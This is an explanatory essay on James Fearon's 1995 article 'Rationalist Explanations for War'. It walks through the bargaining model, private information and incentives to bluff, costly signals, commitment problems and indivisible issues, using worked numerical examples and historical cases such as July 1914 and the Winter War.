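# James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995): argument, reception and durability

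## Why is war a puzzle if both sides know that it is costly?

James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) is a political science article about why states go to war when war is costly to both sides. Fearon wrote it as an assistant professor at the University of Chicago. He now holds a chair at Stanford, and the university's page *James Fearon* lists civil and interstate war and ethnic conflict among his research interests.

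People usually explain the recurrence of costly wars in one of three ways. Leaders may be irrational and overlook the costs, they may be rational but leave soldiers and citizens to bear the costs, or they may weigh every cost and risk and still end up fighting. Fearon considered only the third possibility and called such accounts rationalist explanations. He also treated each state as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of aims who both collects the gains of a war and bears its losses. Real governments are not unitary, and Fearon said he thought domestic politics very important in practice. He left it out because, he argued, nobody can tell how much irrationality or bad domestic politics contributes to war without first knowing whether rational, unified states would fight at all.

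Neorealism, the dominant theory of international relations at the time, also depended on the answer. Neorealists trace war to the structure of the international system, not to human nature or the defects of particular countries. If rational, unitary states would never fight, neorealism cannot explain war.

### The cost that both sides could have saved

As Fearon read them, most scholars of war divided wars into unwanted ones, which leaders stumbled into, and wanted ones, which leaders chose as a costly but worthwhile gamble. Only the unwanted wars seemed to need much explaining. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe the same older outlook, in which a state fought because it valued territory or status above the costs of war, and the explanation was complete once the analyst had found that motive.

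Fearon thought this outlook missed the problem. Suppose a war ends with one country holding 70 percent of a contested province. If the two governments had agreed on that same line beforehand, each would hold the land it holds now, and no one would have died in the fighting. Fearon called this ex post inefficiency, meaning that both sides would have been better off with the same result and no war. It applies to any war, small or large. It applies even to a victor whose gains far exceed its losses, since that victor would have done better still by getting the same gains without fighting. The one exception is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

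Both governments know before a war that they will suffer losses, so why don't they reach a deal that avoids them? The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, named this the inefficiency puzzle of war. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell likens it to the economist John Hicks's paradox about strikes, in which workers lose wages and firms lose output although the two could have signed the final contract on the first day. He also credits Thomas Schelling with observing in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations.

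### Three explanations that stop short

Fearon examined the usual rationalist explanations for war and found that three of them do not address what prevents the two sides from reaching a settlement.

The best-known explanation for war is anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Fearon accepted that anarchy makes international politics very different from life inside a well-ordered state. But anarchy explains only why states are able to use force, not why they would choose war when a less destructive method could yield the same result.

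Fearon had a similar objection to the security dilemma, the idea that one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbor less safe. An insecure state might buy weapons and so frighten another into attacking. If the first state foresaw the attack and armed anyway, anyone who blames the dilemma for the war is assuming that no acceptable deal existed, which is what they need to prove. If it did not foresee the attack, the war was caused by a miscalculation, and someone has to explain why the two governments could not have corrected it by talking to each other.

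Preventive war, which a declining state starts before its rival grows stronger, seems a better explanation. Fearon thought it could be rational because the rising state may be unable to bind itself to a peaceful deal, but the usual argument leaves this reason out. The usual argument is that the declining state does better to fight now than to face an attack later on worse terms. Fearon pointed out that the rising state has every reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, and asked why it would not offer concessions, now and in the future, that would make the attack pointless. He also asked why the declining state should expect to be attacked at all if deals better than war will still exist later.

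The third explanation, and the most intuitive, is that two states fight because each expects to gain more than it will lose. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalized this in the early 1980s, arguing that war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. But this compares war with the current peace, which is only one of the possible peaceful outcomes. A state that prefers war to the present border may still prefer some other border to war. To show that fighting was rational for both sides, one would have to show that it was better than every available settlement, and Fearon's central result is that under broad conditions it cannot be.

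### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A's share is x, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and B's share is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise B takes everything. Whoever wins, A bears a cost cA and B bears a cost cB, both greater than zero. Fearon calls war in this form a costly lottery.

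For the moment let each state value a share at exactly its size. Then the value of war to each side is its average winnings minus its cost:

- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA
- for B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB = 1 − p − cB

A prefers a peaceful division to war if its share x is larger than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − cB, which rearranges to x being smaller than p + cB. Both conditions hold for every x between p − cA and p + cB, an interval called the bargaining range. Its ends are the states' reservation values, the worst settlements that each would accept rather than fight. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so a range exists whenever fighting costs anything.

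Fearon gives the example of two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player. Neither will accept less than that, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more, which in whole dollars runs from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In the notation above, p is 0.5, cA and cB are both 0.2, and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Together the players can expect only $60 from fighting, and the $40 they would lose equals the width of the range.

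Fearon measured the costs of war in this model relative to the value of the prize, so cA is large if A expects heavy casualties, but also if A expects light ones and hardly cares about the issue. A low cost means that the state wants the prize badly or minds the fighting little. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, reads the term in the same way, as a measure of resolve: a state's willingness to fight, given how it values the issue and the costs of war. A more resolved state has a better reservation value, so the bargaining range is narrower at its end. Two very resolute opponents have little room for a deal, though they still have some.

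The model also applies to wars that end without total victory. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* derive the same range and note that p can equally stand for the share of the territory that a state expects to hold after the fighting, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

The expected-benefits argument requires both states to prefer war to the status quo. If q is A's current share of the territory, then p − cA must exceed q, and 1 − p − cB must exceed 1 − q. Adding these conditions gives 1 − cA − cB > 1, which is impossible if war is costly. As Powell shows, at most one of the two states can want to fight over the existing division, provided that they agree on the odds and do not love risk. The other state then has a reason to offer concessions to avoid war.

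### What the result assumes

Fearon listed three assumptions behind the result and thought none of them especially strong.

Fearon assumed that there is some true probability p that A would win. The two governments need not know p. They may estimate it differently, and if both are optimistic, they may fail to see that there are deals both would prefer to war. But their conflicting estimates cannot both be right. If A's real chance of winning is 60 percent, B's is 40 percent, whatever the generals on either side believe. Rational governments know that the two chances must add up to 100 percent, so they should know that some deal would be better for both than war, even if they cannot tell which one. It still has to be explained why two rational governments would go on disagreeing about their chances.

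He also assumed that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Roughly, a leader choosing between half the prize for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing would prefer the half or be indifferent. The proof of the general result is then short. Suppose a settlement gives A the share p, which is what war would yield on average before costs. A risk-neutral or risk-averse state values that share at p or more, which is better than the p − cA it expects from war. The same reasoning applies to B, so both sides always prefer a division in proportion to their odds of victory to war. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both prefer, and if both sides are risk-averse, a range exists even when fighting has no costs.

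The assumption rules out players who like to take risks. Suppose that both players in the $100 example care about the square of their share, so that half the money is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. If the full $100 is worth 1, war is still worth 0.3 to each player, but each now needs about $55 to be as well off as in a fight. Two shares of $55 add up to more than $100, so no split can satisfy both players. Fearon doubted that many leaders have been this willing to gamble, because a ruler who keeps accepting such bets can expect to lose his state and his office. He allowed that Hitler might have been an exception.

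The remaining assumption is that the issue can be divided finely enough for some outcome to fall inside the range. This can fail when a dispute has only a few possible resolutions. If A must get either everything or nothing, x can only be 0 or 1, and neither lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Fearon accepted this logic but thought such cases were rare, since states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell (2006) later argued that a bargain better than war exists even when states like to gamble or the prize is indivisible, because both sides would gain from a lottery with the same odds as war but without the fighting.

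### Why relative power moves the range without closing it

In the model, neither a great imbalance of power nor a near-perfect balance makes war likely by itself, because p enters both reservation values in the same way. If A becomes stronger, A demands more, and B will concede more because its prospects in a war have worsened by the same amount. The table keeps each side's cost at 0.2 and changes only the odds.

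| A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | between 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | above 0.7, up to 1 |

In the last row, B would rather surrender everything than fight, so the range stops at the edge of the territory. It is shorter than the ranges in the other rows but not empty.

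Scholars have long disagreed about which distribution of power makes peace safest. One school holds that it is an even balance, because neither side dares to demand much. Another holds that it is dominance by one side, because the weaker side would be foolish to resist. Powell observed that both are partly right, since a weaker state is more willing to accept any given demand but also faces larger demands. He modeled two states that trade offers and counteroffers and can attack at any point. When each knows the other's payoffs, they never fight, whatever the distribution of power. Suppose that A holds half the territory and would win a war nine times in ten. After costs, war is worth 0.7 to A, more than the 0.5 it has. B therefore raises A's share to 0.7 and keeps 0.3, because B would expect a net loss from war.

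Lake and Wan's claim that power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war, is correct for states that know each other's payoffs but too strong as a general rule. When Powell made each state unsure of the other's costs, the risk of war depended on the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of territory. Where the two roughly matched, neither side had anything to gain by force and the risk was zero. As the gap widened, the risk generally rose. A lopsided balance of power can therefore be dangerous if the division of territory does not reflect it, but only when something else, such as uncertainty about costs, keeps the two sides from finding a deal.

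Fearon considered three reasons states might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to bluff about it or hide it. They may face a commitment problem, in which such a deal exists but at least one party would have reason to break it. Or the issue may be indivisible. He said that all three already appeared, in various forms, in the large literature on the causes of war. He found the first two compelling both in theory and in the historical record, and by the end of the article he counted only those two. He considered indivisibility logically sound but weak, because leaders usually fail to devise a compromise for reasons other than the nature of the issue, often their own domestic politics.

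## How can private information lead rational states to war?

Scholars have often blamed wars on miscalculation, sometimes of military strength. The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in 1973 that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. At other times, one state seizes something its rival cares about, wrongly believing that the rival will not fight. Writers have explained the Korean War by two such mistakes, in which North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend the South and the United States then misjudged Chinese willingness to defend the North.

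Fearon agreed that such mistakes can make a deal impossible. Suppose fighting costs each player in the $100 example $20. If both are sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. But some split is acceptable to both unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent.

Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its opponent does not. It explains a war only if something stops the two sides from sharing it. Otherwise they could pool what they knew and arrive at the same odds of victory, and a government unsure whether its rival would fight could ask. Fearon wondered why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

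Fearon argued that states have incentives to misrepresent what they know. They want to avoid the costs of war, but they also want a good deal. A state may try to win concessions or scare off later challengers by exaggerating its strength or willingness to fight. It may also hide its strength to protect a plan of attack, or hide its willingness to fight so that it does not look like the aggressor.

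### A demand that risks war

Fearon used a model to show how uncertainty can produce a war. In the model, state A makes one demand and state B must accept it or fight. In a new version of the $100 example, both sides still know that the odds are even and that war costs A $20, but only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40.

For B, fighting is worth $50 minus the cost of war. If A demands $60, B keeps $40 by giving in, so it fights only if its cost is below $10, which happens a quarter of the time. War is worth $30 to A, so by demanding $60 A expects 0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $30 = $52.50, more than it would expect from any other demand.

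| A's demand | B fights if its cost is below | Chance of war | What A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | none | $50.00 |
| $55 | $5 | 12.5% | $51.88 |
| $60 | $10 | 25% | $52.50 |
| $70 | $20 | 50% | $50.00 |
| $80 | $30 | 75% | $42.50 |
| $90 | $40 | certain | $30.00 |

If A demands 50 + d dollars, with d between 0 and 40, the probability of war is d/40 and A's expected payoff is 50 + d/2 − d²/40 dollars, which is highest at d = 10.

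Suppose B's cost turns out to be $4. B rejects the demand, and the war is worth $46 to B and $30 to A. Both would have been better off with $50 each. A knew B would accept an even split whatever B's cost, but did not offer one because that would usually have given away more than necessary. A accepts some risk of war in return for better terms when B gives in.

The risk A accepts depends on its own cost of fighting. If war cost A nothing, it would demand $70 and face an even chance of war. If war cost A $40 or more, it would demand only $50 and take no risk. Fearon proved more generally that if A cannot learn B's cost and A's own cost is small enough, A's best demand always carries some chance of war.

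The two sides in this example agree about their relative power, but uncertainty about resolve is enough to lead them to war. Blainey was therefore wrong to treat disagreement about strength as necessary for war. An outside observer who knows no more than A also cannot tell whether B will reject the demand, which is why Erik Gartzke argued in 1999 that such theories leave individual wars largely unpredictable.

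### Why B's words change nothing

Now suppose B can make an announcement before A chooses its demand. If A asked for $50 from a state that vowed to fight over anything more, and $70 from a state that made no such vow, every B would make the vow, whatever its cost of fighting, because the vow carries no penalty and brings a smaller demand. A would therefore learn nothing from it and would go back to demanding $60, and the chance of war would still be one in four.

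Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because they carry no penalty. Fearon proved that cheap talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war in any equilibrium where A does not choose its demand at random. He suspected that the same holds when A may randomize, but could not prove it. He also allowed that cheap talk might matter if states meet often enough in similar disputes to have a reputation for honesty worth protecting.

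Fearon's main example was the crisis of July 1914. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On July 18 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have issued the same warning even if it had meant to back down.

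The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also had reason to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria. If this became known, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could lose him the backing of the Social Democrats and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. As a result, Fearon suggested, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily. The July crisis fits the theory well, because one side told the truth and was not believed, and the other avoided asking about British intentions even though it badly needed to know them.

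Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min (2019) studied documents from the Berlin Crisis and found that elites often considered private statements more credible than public ones (cited in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, 2025). Cheap-talk models predict the opposite, since a leader faces no political penalty at home for abandoning a threat nobody there has heard. Reputation might explain the finding, because the governments involved expected to go on dealing with each other for years.

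### Costly signals

If a state's words alone are not believed, it can send a costly signal, an act that conveys resolve because a less resolved state would be unwilling to take it. Fearon listed building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who failed to carry them out. He admitted that a leader's embarrassment does not strictly belong in his theory, which treats the state as a single actor with no voters to answer to.

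Such signals can make war less likely by correcting a rival's mistake, but they can also make it more likely. A resolved state fears war less than an unresolved one does, so the easiest way to show resolve is to do something that might start a war. In Fearon's account, a rational state may run that risk deliberately to show that it will fight if it does not get a good deal. It may even fight a war it expects to lose. He thought that Finland may have fought the Soviet Union, and the Chechens Russia, partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue.

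*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a defender to show resolve. It can spend money in advance that it won't recover, for instance on deployments or exercises, or it can create audience costs, the penalty leaders face at home for backing down. Suppose that an unresolved defender values the disputed object at $40, and that a convincing show of resolve deters half of all challengers. A successful bluff would be worth $20 on average, so a resolved defender must spend $20 to set itself apart. Audience costs would have to be $40, because a bluffer incurs them only when a challenger attacks anyway. A resolved defender never incurs them, since it fights when attacked, so audience costs are the better option if a government can make them that large.

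Audience costs are a more dangerous way to signal resolve than spending money. In the model, spending money leads to war only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nothing could deter. Audience costs lead to war at least as often, and can do so more often in two ways. If they are high, an unresolved defender may prefer fighting to the humiliation of retreat, and so fight where it would otherwise have conceded. If they are too low to stop bluffing, challengers will sometimes test a defender they suspect of bluffing and find that it is resolved. Sawada and colleagues note that there is little evidence that real audience costs are usually high enough to bind leaders.

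They propose that a government commit itself, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, to a rule that fixes what it will spend at each level of resolve. The rule could be a law or an automated system. The government could still fight or back down, but an unresolved one could no longer copy the spending of a resolved one. A small visible expense would then be as informative as a large one, and the risk of war would be no higher than with ordinary spending. If the defender is more likely than not to be resolved, the cheapest rule makes the unresolved government spend, so spending becomes a sign of weakness. The model's weak point is its assumption that a government cannot break the rule, since an unresolved one would gain by doing so in a crisis.

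In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, two groups may both want peace but suspect each other of being hostile. Costly private reassurance makes conflict less likely to start. But if these messages can leak, a failed overture enters the public record, and the resulting distrust can prolong a conflict.

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, find that better private information can make peace more likely. In their model of a crisis, each side decides how long to hold out while the risk of a disaster grows. When both sides learn more accurately what winning is worth to them, and keep it to themselves, peace becomes more likely because a side that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one concession is enough to end the crisis. Raising the stakes makes peace less likely because both sides hold out longer. Neither side can offer a compromise in this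 model, so the results do not carry over directly to Fearon's bargaining model.

### What Japan could not tell Russia

Fearon used the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show that states can also have reason to hide their strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that decided on war on February 4, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates added up to well over 100 percent.

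In 1903 Japan and Russia exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia conceded almost nothing. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would draw resources away from Europe, but they expected Japan to settle for less because it was weaker.

Japan knew things that Russia did not. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that had seen little fighting. Most historians of the war believe that Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same, so Japan had good reason to correct Russia's estimate of its strength. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder for Japan. Britain, Japan's new ally, had a better idea of Japanese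 strength than Russia did.

Secrecy may not fully explain why Russians underestimated Japan, however. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, wrote that many Russians scorned the Japanese military. Nish thought that Japanese secrecy might have encouraged this view, but prejudice would have had the same effect. Fearon also conceded that nobody had yet worked out the theory of how hiding strength leads to war as fully as the theory of bluffing about resolve.

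### Must rational governments agree on the odds?

Fearon argued that rational governments can disagree about their chances of winning a war only if they have different information. He took this from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an uncertain event. The underlying idea is what economists call the common-prior assumption, that both sides start from the same probabilities, so if they later disagree, they must have learned different things.

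The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objected in 2000 that well-informed experts disagree all the time. Sports commentators with the same excellent information about a coming game still predict different results, and wars are harder to predict than games. Fearon had already accepted in his 1995 article that military analysts with the same facts could reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. He classed this as bounded rationality, meaning limits on people's ability to reason. Such disagreements can cause wars, but in his terms they are not a rationalist explanation.

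That answer keeps the theory consistent but somewhat narrows the range of wars it can explain. If Kirshner is right about how experts behave, two governments that had shared all their private information could still go to war over an honest difference of opinion.

### Can shared optimism cause a war?

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argued that private information cannot lead two rational governments to war by making each expect to do well. They gave an example with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins a dollar from the other player, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

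Suppose Alice and Bob each plan to play only with a 4 or better, since that beats an average roll. A 4 can then at best tie, so both should decline with a 4. Now a 5 can at best tie, so they should decline with a 5 as well. If they play only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so they never play. An opponent's willingness to play is bad news about one's chances. Fey and Ramsay proved that the same holds for war if war requires both sides to choose it and either can opt for a settlement instead. They extended the result to some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as ignoring bad news.

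Their conclusion depends on the assumption that either side can stop the war. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), objected that no state has this power over an opponent that prefers fighting to the terms on offer. They added a hotline to the standard bargaining model, so that a state content with the status quo could always prevent an attack by reopening talks. War never occurred in this version, but the contented state also never made concessions, even when both sides knew everything about each other, because its rival could not fight without its consent.

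Slantchev and Tarar argued that in the standard model, optimism on both sides does lead to war. Suppose that A must offer B a share of $100 without knowing whether B would win a war 70 percent of the time or only 30 percent, and that war costs each side $20. A strong B will accept $50 or more, and a weak B will accept $10. Offering $50 guarantees peace and leaves A with $50. Offering $10 leaves A with $90 if B is weak, but if B is strong it leads to war, from which A can expect only $10. The low offer is better for A if A thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. War therefore breaks out exactly when A is confident that B is weak but B is in fact strong, which they count as optimism on both sides.

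Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this reply. Once B turns down $10, A knows that B is strong and would rather offer $50 than fight, but under the model's rules it cannot make a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar answered that if B could have any of three levels of strength, A might remain hopeful after one refusal and gamble again. They also thought it realistic that a crisis reaches a point after which any offer comes too late. In a later manuscript, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay maintained that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for war.

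Part of this dispute is about the meaning of optimism. Fey and Ramsay call a state optimistic if it expects more from war than from a settlement. A is not optimistic in this sense in the $60 example, because it values war at $30 and could have had $50 for certain. It takes the risk because it hopes that B will give in. Slantchev and Tarar are more convincing about how wars start, since a state can usually attack without its victim's consent. Neither side denies that private information can lead to war.

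The dice example suggests a test of whether hidden military strength causes many wars. If it does, rational leaders should reason as Alice does: when an opponent refuses to back down, they should infer that it may be stronger than they thought and lower their own estimate of winning. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He concluded that bounded rationality may explain more disagreements about military power than private information does. This weakens his own account of 1904, which implies that Japan's firmness should have made the Russians reconsider their chances. The evidence for hidden resolve as a cause of war is stronger than the evidence for hidden strength.

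## When do states fight even though neither hides anything?

Two governments that know each other's strength and resolve perfectly may still go to war because of a commitment problem. Nobody can enforce a deal between them, so it lasts only while both prefer it to fighting. Fearon described three situations in which this anarchy can ruin a deal, though he did not think it always does: when striking first brings a large advantage, when one side is growing stronger, and when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Neither state has secrets or changes its aims in these situations.

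### The advantage of striking first

Fearon imagined two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. People often cooperate because they can punish a cheat the next time they meet, but a gunslinger who is shot in the back won't be alive to retaliate.

For states, let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and ps its chance if B attacks first. A will keep a deal only if its share is at least pf − cA, and B will keep it only if A's share is at most ps + cB. No share meets both conditions if pf − ps is greater than the two sides' combined costs, cA + cB. In the table, each side's cost is again 0.2.

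| A's odds if it attacks first | A's odds if B attacks first | Shares for A that neither side would attack to change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | none |

In the last row, each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both that much. Both would still do better with an even split than with a war in which each is equally likely to strike first, because such a war is worth only 0.3 to each. But neither can commit to not launching a surprise attack.

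Fearon noted that people also use "offensive advantage" to mean that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, or that wars tend to end in total victory or total defeat. Neither condition creates this commitment problem. The first only narrows the range of stable deals, and the second may widen it, because states that care mainly about survival will find war more frightening.

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every stable deal. European leaders in 1914 placed extreme value on striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought such advantages were more likely to make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides prefer to war, which leaves less room for error when states are also bluffing.

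### A rival that is growing stronger

Fearon considered preventive war more common than preemptive war. He cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Fearon modeled this as a dispute that runs over many periods. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 a year. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts it or fights a war whose winner takes the whole territory from then on. Both states care less about the future than the present, so a gain next year is worth d times the same gain now. If this discount factor d is 0.9, holding the whole territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. Let war cost B 2, the value of the whole territory for two years.

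Suppose A would win a war this year with probability 0.4, but from next year on with probability 0.7. If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. A will then demand nine-tenths of the territory, because the remaining tenth, held forever, is also worth 1 to B. Discounted to this year, that is 0.9. Even if A gave B the entire territory for this year, which is worth 1, B would get only 1.9 from peace. This is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

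Suppose A's chance of winning rises only to 0.45. B can expect to keep 0.35 of the territory from next year on, which is worth 3.15 today. If A lets B have at least 0.85 of the territory this year, B does at least as well as it would by fighting, so there is no war.

In general, if A's odds rise from p1 to p2, B attacks when d × p2 − p1 is greater than cB × (1 − d)². With these figures the right-hand side is 0.02. The left-hand side is 0.23 when A's odds rise to 0.7 and 0.005 when they rise to 0.45.

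A deal better than war exists even in the first case. If A took 0.4 of the territory every year, B would have 6 instead of the 4 it expects from war, and A would have 4 instead of 4 minus its costs. But next year A will be strong enough to get 0.9, and nobody can make it keep taking only 0.4.

B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger. It does not fear a later attack, because A never attacks in this model. Fearon's example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to raise oil prices, whatever Saddam Hussein's intentions were.

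The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining position would not worsen and it would have no reason to attack now. The rising state may also be able to prevent war by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon saw this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. He thought fear of Russia's growing army made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but probably did not cause the war by itself.

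### Land that makes its owner stronger

The territory that states often fight over is sometimes itself a source of military power. The Golan Heights, for instance, give whoever holds them a military advantage. Giving up such land strengthens a rival, which may soon make larger demands, so a state may refuse to give up any. The obstacle is that the rival cannot commit itself to making no further demands, though to an outsider the land may look indivisible.

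Fearon's example was the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Fearon suggested that Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do this may have led or contributed to a war that both sides clearly wished to avoid. He added that private information also caused trouble in the negotiations.

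Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that successive concessions of useful land usually don't lead the weaker side to fight. In his model, each side's odds in a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous period. If the odds change smoothly with territory, the two states never fight. Instead, the state making the demands repeatedly takes a piece of land small enough that its rival would rather give it up than go to war, which Schelling had called "salami tactics."

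With the same discount factor of 0.9, a war cost of 2, and a chance of winning equal to the share of territory held, each slice is 2 percent of the total. A state that starts with half the land has all of it after 25 periods. If land had no effect on power, the same state would get 20 percent at once and then nothing more. Fear of later demands makes the weaker side give up less at a time, but it still loses all its land.

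How this process ends depends on how much territory affects a state's chances of winning a war. If a little more land improves those chances a great deal, the side that starts ahead gradually absorbs all or nearly all of the other. If it improves them only slightly, the two states move toward a roughly equal division and stay there.

War becomes possible when a small transfer of land would sharply change the odds of winning a later war. Fearon imagined two states, A and B, with capitals at opposite ends of a territory and a river halfway between them. Any foothold across the river leads to a quick conquest. Suppose A becomes strong enough to prefer war to holding half the territory. A small slice beyond the river might satisfy A if A could commit to asking for no more, but that slice would let A win the next war, so B fights rather than give up any land. War can also occur if land changes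 hands only in whole pieces. If states care enough about the future, even a small piece may be too much to concede.

This result makes the Winter War a less certain example. It fits only if losing the islands would have made Finland's military prospects suddenly much worse. Fearon's evidence is that the Finns distrusted Stalin, and distrust alone would not have prevented a series of small concessions.

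### When power shifts faster than a deal can follow

Powell argued that all three commitment problems work the same way. In each, one side faces a large and rapid loss of power if it keeps the peace. A declining state loses power because its rival is growing. A state that bargains instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to strike first. A state that gives up a mountain pass or a river bank immediately makes its rival stronger.

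In Powell's account, war follows if the shift in what one side can secure by force is larger than the surplus, which is what the two sides together save by staying at peace. For example, A and B dispute a $100 prize, and war would destroy a fifth of it, so peace saves $20. If A now has a 40% chance of winning, war would give A $32 and B $48 on average. If A's chance is about to rise to 70%, A will soon be able to secure $56 by force, $24 more than now. A will then accept no less than that, so B can count on at most $44 if it waits. B therefore attacks now, when war would give it $48 on average. If A's chance will rise only to 60%, B can keep as much as $52 by waiting and has no reason to attack.

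War follows if the probability of winning shifts by more than the fraction that war destroys divided by the fraction that survives, which here is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. This holds for patient states, which care little about what they get in the short time before the shift.

War comes more easily in Fearon's preventive-war model than in Powell's version, mainly because A makes all the demands and leaves B no more than it could get by fighting. A rise in A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.47 would be enough. In Powell's version, B makes the offers and keeps the whole surplus, which helps offset its loss of power. Who makes the offers also matters when states bargain over strategic land. If the dissatisfied state makes the demands, any sudden jump in its chance of winning can lead patient states to war, but if the state giving up the land makes the offers, the jump must be larger than 0.25 when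 war destroys a fifth of the prize.

Powell also applied the idea to politics inside a state. Suppose two states have even odds in a war over the $100, and war destroys a fifth of it. A ruling faction keeps 80 percent of whatever its state holds if it stays in office and 20 percent if it doesn't. In peacetime it has an even chance of staying, but a victory would make its position safe. War is then worth half of 80 percent of $80 to the faction, or $32. A peaceful settlement is worth half of the state's share to the faction, on average, so it will not settle for less than $64. The other state expects $40 from war, so it will concede no more than $60. They fight because the faction's domestic opponents cannot promise to reward it for keeping the peace. Fearon's definition excludes this explanation, since two unitary states in the same position would not fight.

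### Can a territory be impossible to divide?

Fearon doubted that indivisible issues explain many wars and had trouble finding even one good example. He mentioned the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, but even that did not wholly convince him. He noted that states can add other concessions to a deal, take turns holding the thing in dispute, or draw lots for it.

Other scholars think indivisible territory is more common and more important. In *The Path to Intractability*, Ron Hassner argues that territory becomes harder to divide as a dispute ages, because people come to see it as a single whole with definite borders and find it harder to think of a substitute. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) examines holy places that more than one group claims, including Jerusalem and the site at Ayodhya claimed by both Hindus and Muslims. Monica Toft attributes ethnic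 violence to the indivisibility of territory.

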